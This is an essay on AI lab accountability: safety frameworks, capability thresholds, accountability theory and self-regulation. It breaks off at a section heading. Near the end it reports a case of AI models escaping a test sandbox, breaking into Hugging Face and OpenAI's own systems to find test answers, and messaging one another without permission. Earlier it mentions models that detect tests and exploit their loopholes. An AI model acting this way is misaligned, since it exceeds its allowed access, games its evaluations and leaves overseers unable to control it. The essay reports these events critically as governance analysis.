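# Holding AI labs to account when they do not say which dangerous capabilities they watch for or how they would respond

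## What labs test for and what a safety framework says

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They are usually the first to learn that a new model can do something dangerous, and they decide how to respond. To judge that decision, outsiders need to know what the lab was looking for and what it had said it would do. Labs that disclose this do so in a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities the lab watches for, the level at which each becomes a concern, and the lab's planned response. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. All three cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones.

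### Dangerous capabilities and the tests for them

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition excludes false answers, bias and most other common complaints about chatbots.

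Most frameworks cover the same few dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' documents by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as the most common. Many companies also include chemical weapons, and several add radiological and nuclear weapons. The fear with all these weapons is that a model could supply knowledge and troubleshooting that used to take years of training. With cyberattacks, it is that a model could find and exploit security flaws with little human help.

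Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company watches for automated AI research because a model that could do the work of a lab's own scientists might speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause.

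Fewer frameworks cover loss of control, where the model itself is the source of the harm, and they use various names for it. Anthropic is concerned about systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that can conceal their actions well enough to carry out sabotage. The company thinks this is most likely, in the near term, inside an AI lab, where a model could tamper with the training of its successor or with the evidence about its own safety.

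Labs test for these abilities in several ways. The cheapest is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to get the model to help them plan an attack and then rate how useful it was. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources. The participants are often non-experts, because the worry is mostly about them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), which reflects discussions among the industry association's member companies, recommends combining such methods because one result is unlikely to settle whether a model is dangerous.

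A model that refuses to answer will score badly on any of these tests, whatever it knows. Labs therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, trained without the safeguards. A newer problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

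### One rule, from threat to response

Safety frameworks use if-then rules. If a model reaches a certain level of a dangerous capability, the lab takes certain steps. Anthropic (2026) explains that it chose this form because the risks it had in mind did not exist yet when it wrote its first policy in 2023, so it could only commit to what it would do once they arrived. Its rule on biological and chemical weapons, as applied to the model it released in September 2026 as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is a good example because Anthropic published most of the steps.

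The threat is a person or small group with some scientific schooling who wants to make a known weapon but lacks the skill. To turn that into a rule, the lab needs a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which it says it will act. Anthropic's threshold for this threat, CB-1, is reached when a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it when it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

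Other labs set much the same threshold in slightly different words. OpenAI's is whether a model gives "novices" meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because each new model may seem to add little when compared with whatever is online today, including last year's AI models, even as the total help available keeps growing. The word "significantly" matters more, and nobody has defined it precisely. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement about how much help is too much, and that this makes companies hard to compare.

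Next come the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model (a system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a lab publishes with a release) gives these results for known weapons:

| Test | Mark Anthropic set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks in planning how to acquire a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions that include images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
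| Designing DNA fragments that escape screening by gene-synthesis companies | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens, by at least one method | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic has little faith in the DNA test, which can fail workable designs and pass useless ones, and intends to drop it. It also had experts plan catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight equal to a world-leading specialist's. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. As a harmless stand-in for weapons work, teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the general microbiologists',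 and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

From all this, the lab has to reach a finding on whether a particular model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's finding is unclear because it gives two answers. In the executive summary, the company judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed chapter it writes that they "may cross" the threshold, that full confidence is difficult, and that it is treating the model as it conservatively treated earlier ones. The difference matters little in practice because the same safeguards apply either way, and Anthropic explains that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the protections are already in place.

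The last step is the stated response, which is what the lab has said in advance it will do when a model reaches the threshold. For CB-1, Anthropic's policy calls for classifiers (smaller programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), limits on who may use the model without them, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model with no safeguards. This arrangement is why Anthropic uses two product names, Fable and Mythos, for models that share the same weights. Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for users Anthropic has vetted. The response can be broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that an earlier version, Fable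 5, launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic later narrowed the block.

Anthropic found that the model fell short of the higher threshold, CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment based on public evidence, points out that this finding rests mostly on human red-teaming, the part of the testing that outsiders are least able to repeat. Anthropic still restricted access to some advanced biology as a precaution, which went further than its finding required.

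Acting on doubt in this way has become normal. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. One was OpenAI, which classed its product as High in biology in the *ChatGPT agent* system card while admitting that it had no definitive evidence. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Trials in real laboratories might settle the matter, but they take so long that stronger models are released before the results are ready. Erring towards caution is surely right for safety, but it makes it harder to hold a lab to its rule, because an outsider can hardly confirm or refute the lab's claim that it cannot rule out a risk.

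OpenAI went through the same steps with cyberattack a few weeks before Anthropic's release, and faster. Its Critical threshold covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level in Astra, a model still in development. It tightened security, extended its monitoring to all use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. On 3 September, it released Astra with stronger safeguards, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents the model as the company's first to reach Critical. At this level, OpenAI's framework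 requires protections even for internal use, meaning a lab's own use of a model before or without release, which the public cannot observe.

### From the first frameworks to the first laws

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year. Governments were pressing for something similar. The UK government asked companies to publish their safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* notes that same year. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's. Labs revise these documents often, and the version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 is its ninth.

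The practice spread at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government, which announced the commitments with South Korea, the signatories included firms from the United States, China and the Middle East. More companies joined later. The commitments are voluntary, and they set out what a safety framework should contain and how open a company should be about following it.

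Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), follows the order of the if-then rule. Companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. They also agree to describe how they will keep risks within those limits and what they will do if a model exceeds them. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy a model if nothing can bring the risk below the threshold. A closing note adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to do so.

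In Paragraph VII, the companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out all of this, with two exceptions. They may withhold information that would increase risk, such as details that would help someone build a weapon, and sensitive commercial information where disclosure would reveal it "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share what they withhold with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Each exception is reasonable on its own, but the company weighs the benefit to society against its own secrets, and nobody else has the power under the commitments to overrule it. Paragraph VIII, on outside involvement, is weaker still. It requires companies to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics or the public take part in assessing their models and their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company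 could comply by explaining that none of them do.

In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and the European Union began to require the largest developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

In 2023, labs rarely published which dangerous capabilities they watched for or how they would respond. The leading Western labs of 2026 generally do, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The main question now is what labs write in these documents and whether anyone else can check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example from August 2026. For eleven months, the blocking classifiers that are central to Anthropic's stated response on biological weapons had not covered those conversations.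 The public found out because Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report.

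## What it takes to hold a lab to account

Accountability raises the questions of who could demand an explanation from Anthropic for leaving its contractors' conversations unscreened, and what would happen if the explanation was poor. But people use the word for almost any kind of good behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning, which AI researchers have since widely adopted.

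### Bovens's definition

Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wanted to test critics' claim that the European Union's institutions lacked accountability, so he needed a definition that an arrangement could meet or fail. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

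The forum can be a parliament, a court, an inspector, a professional body or the public. These apply different criteria, so an actor can satisfy one and fail another. The actor must have a duty, even if only an informal one, to explain itself to a particular forum. A company that explains itself only when it chooses, and to nobody in particular, is not accountable in this sense, however much it publishes.

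Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of a penalty. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes a possible penalty because it separates answering for one's conduct from merely volunteering information, and Kun (2025) takes the same view in *Can AI be Accountable?*. But for Bovens the penalty can be informal, and it can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, can often only recommend, and relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, had to appear in court, but Bovens also counts the damage that the publicity did to her career as a penalty.

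Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied this test to six ways of governing AI. Rost rated the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices "strong", since makers submit evidence before sale, advisory committees debate it, and the agency can issue recalls. The voluntary commitments of AI labs were rated "failing", because labs choose what to disclose, need not justify their decisions to any forum, and face nobody with the power to penalise them. These are one researcher's ratings, and the "failing" one covers the voluntary commitments, not the newer laws. Bovens counts bad publicity as a penalty, so the claim that nobody can penalise labs is slightly too strong, though bad publicity does a lab little harm unless customers, employees or legislators act on it.

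Bovens wrote about officials and public agencies, which hold power that someone gave them. An AI lab is a private company, so it is less obvious that it owes the public an explanation. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) distinguish two groups to whom the powerful may owe an account, those who entrusted them with power and those affected by their actions. A lab's shareholders can argue that they entrusted it with power. The public mostly has to rely on being affected, unless a law gives it further grounds. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) treats people harmed by someone's blameworthy action as almost always part of the forum. Waiting until a biological weapon has harmed people before deciding who may ask questions would be perverse, so the forum ought to include people at risk.

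Bovens does not include the standard by which the forum judges in his definition of accountability, though he observes that courts provide the least ambiguous kind because they have detailed legal standards to apply. Grant and Keohane do include standards, arguing that information and sanctions both presuppose agreed norms and that without prior obligations there is nothing to account for. Later work on AI has followed them. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, lists standards among seven features of accountability. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for applications built on language models, holds that an accountability relationship exists only when actor, forum, standards, process and implications are all present.

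### Six things the forum needs

A legislative committee that wants to know whether a lab should have released a model has to start with the lab's watch list, the dangerous capabilities it was looking for. If the lab publishes tests for biological weapons and nothing on cyberattack, the model may be weak at cyberattack, or nobody may have checked. Without the list, the committee cannot see what the lab left out.

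The committee also needs a threshold. Outsiders can interpret Anthropic's virology result because the company named the experts' average as the mark in advance. A mark on one test is only part of a capability threshold, but the whole threshold needs to be set in advance for the same reason. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, argues that a benchmark result has no public authority until a document specifies what decision it can support. A lab with a threshold gap can see the result before deciding that it is acceptable.

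The lab also has to say in advance what it will do when a model reaches the threshold. Otherwise, it can present whatever it did as the plan, and the committee cannot ask, while there is still time, whether the plan would work. The watch list, the threshold and this stated response make up the standard, and all three have to exist before the results.

The committee then needs a reported finding to learn whether the rule applied. A gap in reporting is most serious when a lab uses a model only internally, because outsiders have no product to try and may have no sign that the model exists.

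Without a way to check a lab's finding, outsiders have only the lab's word for it, which leaves a verification gap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have made few assessments of whether labs follow their frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised audits exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that when outsiders do get private information, labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Rost raises the harder problem that tests can show a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. To verify a finding that a model is below a threshold, the committee would therefore have to ask how hard the lab looked for the capability, because repeating one test and getting the same score would not be enough.

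Finally, the lab has to face possible consequences. If there is an enforcement gap, the lab can carry on even after the committee concludes that it acted badly.

All this assumes that the committee has the standing to question the lab and that the elements support one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against, and a penalty for breaking a rule has little effect if nobody can detect the breach. A lab can supply the watch list, threshold, stated response and finding itself, but independent verification and penalties must come from outside, which limits what better safety frameworks can achieve.

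### Transparency, compliance, liability and the responsibility gap

Bovens regards transparency as a prerequisite for accountability, though people often treat the two as the same. A forum needs information, but publishing it does not guarantee that anyone in particular will examine it or be able to act on it. Publication may not even lead to understanding. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, recalls that when Reddit released code showing how its content moderation worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. Readers of a 200-page system card could easily disagree in the same way.

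A lab can comply with a rule without being accountable, if nobody outside can tell whether it has complied, and it can still be accountable for breaking the rule. Novelli and colleagues treat compliance as one of four goals that accountability can serve, alongside reporting, oversight and enforcement. Lechterman sees the main job of accountability as checking conduct against standards that people have already settled, and holds that no theory of accountability can supply those standards. A lab could therefore have all six elements in place and still have a threshold so high that very dangerous models never reached it.

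Legal liability is narrower than accountability. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), a survey of the field, defines liability as legal responsibility, including sanctions for misbehaviour, and treats it as part of accountability. A court is one of several forums that can hold a lab to account, and it hears an ordinary claim for damages only after somebody has suffered harm. Such claims would not cover a lab that broke its own safety rule but, by luck, harmed nobody.

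*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that the maker or operator of a machine that learns cannot, in principle, predict its behaviour, and so cannot be held morally responsible or liable for it. On this view, society must either give up these machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover what they do.

A lab's accountability gap concerns decisions that people made. Those people may be unable to predict what their model will do next, but they can explain why they released it after seeing the test results. Research on algorithmic accountability can obscure this because it often focuses on explaining the algorithm. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, a case study of a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, quotes a definition of that kind. Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia,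 objects that the focus on opaque algorithms is too narrow, and describes accountability as a social practice of actors and forums with shared norms. This seems clearly right for dangerous capabilities, since a lab that understood its model perfectly would still owe an explanation for releasing it.

### Four imagined labs

Imagine four labs, each with a new model that could help novices make a biological weapon.

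The silent lab tests its model thoroughly, has strict private limits, and delays release for months until its safeguards work, but it publishes nothing about any of this. It may well be the safest of the four, but no forum has any of the six elements. Novelli and colleagues write of such cases, "To be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all." The silence also hurts the lab, since outsiders cannot distinguish it from a reckless competitor that says equally little.

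The rule-breaking lab promises that if its model helps novices by more than a stated amount in an uplift study, it will not release the model without classifiers that block questions about weapons. It then reports that the model exceeded that amount and releases it without the classifiers. Outside testers can confirm the breach by using the product, so this lab is the easiest to hold to account, provided that someone can impose consequences. This gives labs an incentive to stay silent, because a clear rule exposes them to criticism they could otherwise avoid. Real disputes are rarely this clear, since labs can also rewrite their rules.

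The vague lab promises "appropriate" safeguards if a model poses "significant" biological risk, and later reports that the risk is acceptable. No test result could contradict that report. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found a lot of such wording in twelve companies' frameworks, including "may consider" and "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. They concluded that this wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. If a limit were explicit, outsiders could also see any later weakening of it. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn while the methods are immature. But such wording is almost no use to outsiders trying to judge the company, and in one respect the vague lab is worse than the silent one, because it appears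 to be accountable.

A lab might share its watch list, thresholds, planned responses and results with a government agency and nobody else. It may then be fully accountable to the agency, but not to the public. Grant and Keohane describe a similar split at the World Bank, whose officers answer to the governments that empowered them, while critics complain that the Bank does not answer to the people its policies affect. Even the lab's accountability to the agency depends largely on the agency's powers. Rost notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release. An agency in that position has information but cannot impose consequences on the lab. A stronger agency could hold the lab to account on the public's behalf if the agency itself answered to parliament, though voters would have to trust the agency's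 report of what it had seen.

The table shows what a forum would have in each case.

| Element | Gap if it is missing | Silent lab | Rule-breaker | Vague lab | Confiding lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch list | Coverage | No | Yes | Yes | Agency only |
| Threshold | Threshold | No | Yes | In name only | Agency only |
| Stated response | Response | No | Yes | In name only | Agency only |
| Reported finding | Reporting | No | Yes | In name only | Agency only |
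| Verification | Verification | No | Yes | Nothing definite to check | If the agency can inspect or test |
| Consequence | Enforcement | No | If someone can impose one | Unlikely, as no breach is provable | If the agency has the power |

### Could a forum judge by reasonable care instead?

Society judges most dangerous conduct without asking people to publish their own standards first. If a patient dies, a court can ask what a reasonably careful surgeon would have done. A forum could likewise examine a lab's decision afterwards and ask whether a careful lab would have made it. The forum would then not need the lab's watch list, threshold or stated response, and labs would not get to set their own standard.

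This objection has respectable theory behind it. Bovens, like Grant and Keohane, stresses that accountability concerns past conduct. Grant and Keohane also describe a "trustee" model, in which people with power, such as judges, use their own discretion and answer afterwards for whether they performed the duties of their office. Office-holders often have this freedom because of their superior expertise, and labs know more about their models than any overseer does. The objection is also right that accountability requires a standard but the lab does not have to write it. A lab that released a highly capable model with no safety tests would fail any plausible standard of care, whatever it had or had not promised.

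In less extreme cases, it is unclear what reasonable care requires. Surgeons have professional codes, disciplinary tribunals and a long history of court cases. In 2021, Lechterman contrasted tort law, which provides specific standards for negligence, with AI, where standards of harm and wrongdoing are often immature, unclear or controversial. Labs still rely on their own judgement about how much help with weapons is too much. The trustee model has the same difficulty, because someone has to define the duties of an office before anyone can judge how well its holder performed them. Courts could develop a standard for labs case by case, and published frameworks would help them by showing what other labs consider careful, but the first case might arise from a catastrophe.

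I think timing is the more serious weakness.

Stelling and colleagues point out that industries such as aviation and nuclear power became safer by learning from accidents, but that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn. Defenders of reasonable care can reply that people anticipate being judged afterwards and adjust their behaviour, as Bovens himself says. But a lab can adjust only to a standard it can foresee, and the prospect of damages deters it less when a disaster would cause many times more damage than it could pay for. A published rule lets a forum object on the day a lab makes a decision that breaks it, whereas a court may never hear of the decision if the model doesn't hurt anyone.

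A dated prior statement also improves the evidence, because it shows what the lab considered dangerous before anyone knew the outcome. Courts, unlike the public, can force a company to hand over its records, but they read those records knowing how things turned out, and the company can choose whichever justification now fits best.

A forum can therefore hold a lab to account without a prior statement from it where standards are settled and money can repair the harm. Neither condition holds for the worst dangers from AI, so for these the forum needs the lab's statement. It also needs a general standard, because a lab that writes its own rule can write an easy one. Lechterman warns that where many standards compete, companies can pick those that burden them least. Clause 61 of Magna Carta, which Kun uses as an early example of accountability, combined specific and general standards in 1215.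 It let the barons demand redress if the king broke the charter's articles or offended "in any respect against any man".

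## Why labs are well placed to name the dangers, and where that argument stops

The usual argument for letting labs draft the thresholds and the responses, even though a lab could write itself an easy rule, is that nobody else knows enough to do it. Labs see a new capability first, often while only their own staff are using the model, and they employ many of the people who know how to test for it. They also control the things that could reduce the danger, including training, the security around the weights, who gets access and when the model comes out. Legislators and regulators, meanwhile, write rules too slowly for a technology that changes every few months.

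All four premises are at least partly true. OpenAI knew in early August 2026 that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattack, almost a month before the model's release. But the premises support the claim that labs know enough to write the rule much more strongly than the claim that labs should also decide whether they have met it.

### Firms that write their own safety plans

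The argument that firms are well placed to identify their own dangers is older than AI labs. Regulators usually either tell a firm which equipment and methods to use or set a result it must achieve. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, analysed a third option, in which the government requires each firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. This leaves decisions to the people who know most about the risks. Managers may also follow rules more willingly if they wrote them.

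Food safety is their clearest example. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect bacteria. Under rules that took effect in the late 1990s, meat and poultry plants have to find the points in their process where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, monitor it, and decide in advance what to do if they exceed it. This is very close to a safety framework, with a watch list, thresholds and stated responses. The main difference is that inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples. The US Department of Agriculture also set its own limits for salmonella and *E. coli*, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the salmonella limits exceeded the department's powers.

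Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to suit problems where the government cannot cheaply measure the result it cares about, and where firms differ so much, or change so quickly, that no single method suits them all. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, because the goal is to prevent a catastrophe and a regulator cannot wait to see whether one happens. It only partly meets the second, because labs' methods change quickly but there are very few labs. Coglianese and Lazer note that approving plans in advance becomes prohibitively expensive when sites are numerous and regulators are short of staff, and the federal rule on chemical accidents they describe covers more than 25,000 sites. METR counted only twelve companies with published AI frameworks, few enough for a modest agency to read each plan carefully.

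Firms also need a reason to plan honestly and then do what they planned. Coglianese and Lazer model planning and following through as two decisions. Planning costs the firm *C*. Carrying out the plan brings a payoff *M*, which may be negative and which the firm learns only after planning. With no penalties, the firm plans if it expects *M* to be greater than *C*, and follows through if *M* turns out to be positive. If the government adds an expected penalty *P* for not following through, the firm follows through whenever *M* > −*P*, meaning that any loss from carrying out the plan is smaller than the penalty.

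The leading labs began writing frameworks before any law required it, so they evidently thought planning was worthwhile. The difficulty is *M*, because safeguards can turn out to need substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitors. A lab that faces no penalty for skipping such a demanding safeguard needs some other reason to keep its word.

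Enforcing whatever labs promise can backfire. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm with a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, and a 10% chance that it will uncover a measure that helps only the public and would cost the firm $2 million. Before the cost of the planning itself, the firm gains $100,000 on average from planning if it can ignore the public measure, but loses $100,000 if the regulator would force it to carry the measure out. Under enforcement, then, the firm is better off not planning. A law that enforced voluntary frameworks, but did not require labs to write them, would similarly reward labs that wrote none. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the government usually has to require both the planning and the follow-through, and be able to judge both.

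A regulator also has to decide how detailed its requirements should be. Loosely worded rules are as hard for inspectors to check as a lab's vague promises, but rules that specify everything leave firms no freedom to use what they know.

### How well it has worked

The food rules appear to have helped. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons do not control for other causes.

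The plans were often poor. When the Department of Agriculture examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the plant's analysis of its own hazards was incomplete. The department looked at fewer than 1% of its plants, so the true rate might be different. Still, these firms had inside knowledge and a legal duty to list their hazards, and most of those examined had left some out. Coglianese and Lazer suggest a reason to expect this. A firm can most easily hide the hazards that only its own experts would notice, and it has an incentive to hide them if they are expensive to fix.

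The evidence on toxic chemicals is better. Massachusetts requires large users to plan how they could use less, but does not require them to follow their plans or publish them. The state reported a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals during the 1990s and credited the law with at least part of it. But toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, including some with no comparable programme. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, therefore compared plants subject to such rules in 14 states with plants elsewhere, and found that those subject to the rules reduced their toxic releases by more. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* compared states by when they adopted pollution-prevention programmes and what the programmes contained, and also found strong evidence that these programmes can affect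 releases.

Both studies rely on plants to report their own releases. An earlier version of *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms* warns that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A bigger obstacle to applying the results to AI is that labs have less financial incentive to carry out their plans. Using fewer chemicals often saves money, and about 80% of the Massachusetts facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of their planned projects without being required to. Delaying a model or restricting access to it usually costs a lab money. The pollution studies therefore support making labs plan, but they are weak evidence that labs would follow an expensive plan unsupervised.

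### "Trust but verify"

AI policy has its own version of this approach. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, how the state should govern advanced AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended what it called "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their models and safety practices, following standards set by policymakers. Outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents would provide ways to check that information. Drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, the report argued that policy can use an industry's expertise while independently verifying its safety claims.

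*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing the California statute that followed, divides the work in the same way. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then verify their claims. The report also offers a better premise than that regulators are too slow, which is that governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. Requiring companies to disclose evidence now gives governments a basis for better rules later. This is a good reason to let labs go first, but it also implies that governments will revise what the labs wrote.

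The verification half of the scheme is less developed. Singer and colleagues think California still needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Staffing may also be a problem, because the scheme depends on people who are both expert and independent of the labs, and the labs are recruiting from the same small group. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 study and helped write the 2026 report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the 2026 report, has joined OpenAI. Another of that report's writers went to California's Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar and Ball did the work before they moved, and their moves do not make the argument wrong.

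### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, another company noticed an attack by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. Labs therefore don't always see dangers first, although that seems the least doubtful of the four premises.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The test environment should have kept them off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into some of OpenAI's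 own systems. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed unauthorised hacks by their models that summer, but ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that only OpenAI's had escaped from a closed test.

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June alert, which Axios reported. The "agents" are copies of a model working on separate tasks.

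| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start leaving one another messages, which OpenAI had not intended to allow |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices some of this and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, which OpenAI rebuilds before resuming the tests |
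| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own models |

OpenAI took nine days to trace the break-in to its models. By then, about eight weeks had passed since its staff first noticed that something was wrong. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies spoke.

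OpenAI has admitted to several misjudgements. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Its monitoring concentrated on training runs and its staff's everyday use of the models, which it considered the highest-risk work, and did not cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which is a little franker than the "could have" that Axios quotes from the company's technical report.

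The most revealing admission is that the managers who handled the crash in early July did not know about the messages their colleagues had noticed in May. People at OpenAI had seen the warning signs, but those who could have stopped the tests had not understood them. So a lab has the first opportunity to see a danger, but whether it takes that opportunity depends on what it monitors and who hears about the results.

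It is also unclear whether better measurement alone would have helped. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested to journalists that models had become capable in so many areas that companies struggled to keep track. But The Stack, a technology news site, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to an incident of this kind. If that is right, someone had foreseen the danger and the company did not act in time.

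Defenders of the labs can rightly say that no regulator would have spotted those messages in May either, and that much of what the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI. Both points are reasons to make labs report what they see. OpenAI also influenced what others could examine. It asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in but not the sightings in May, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue or the company's response after 19 July. Those omitted events would tell outsiders the most about how OpenAI's staff behaved.

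### Why knowing most does not make a lab a fair judge

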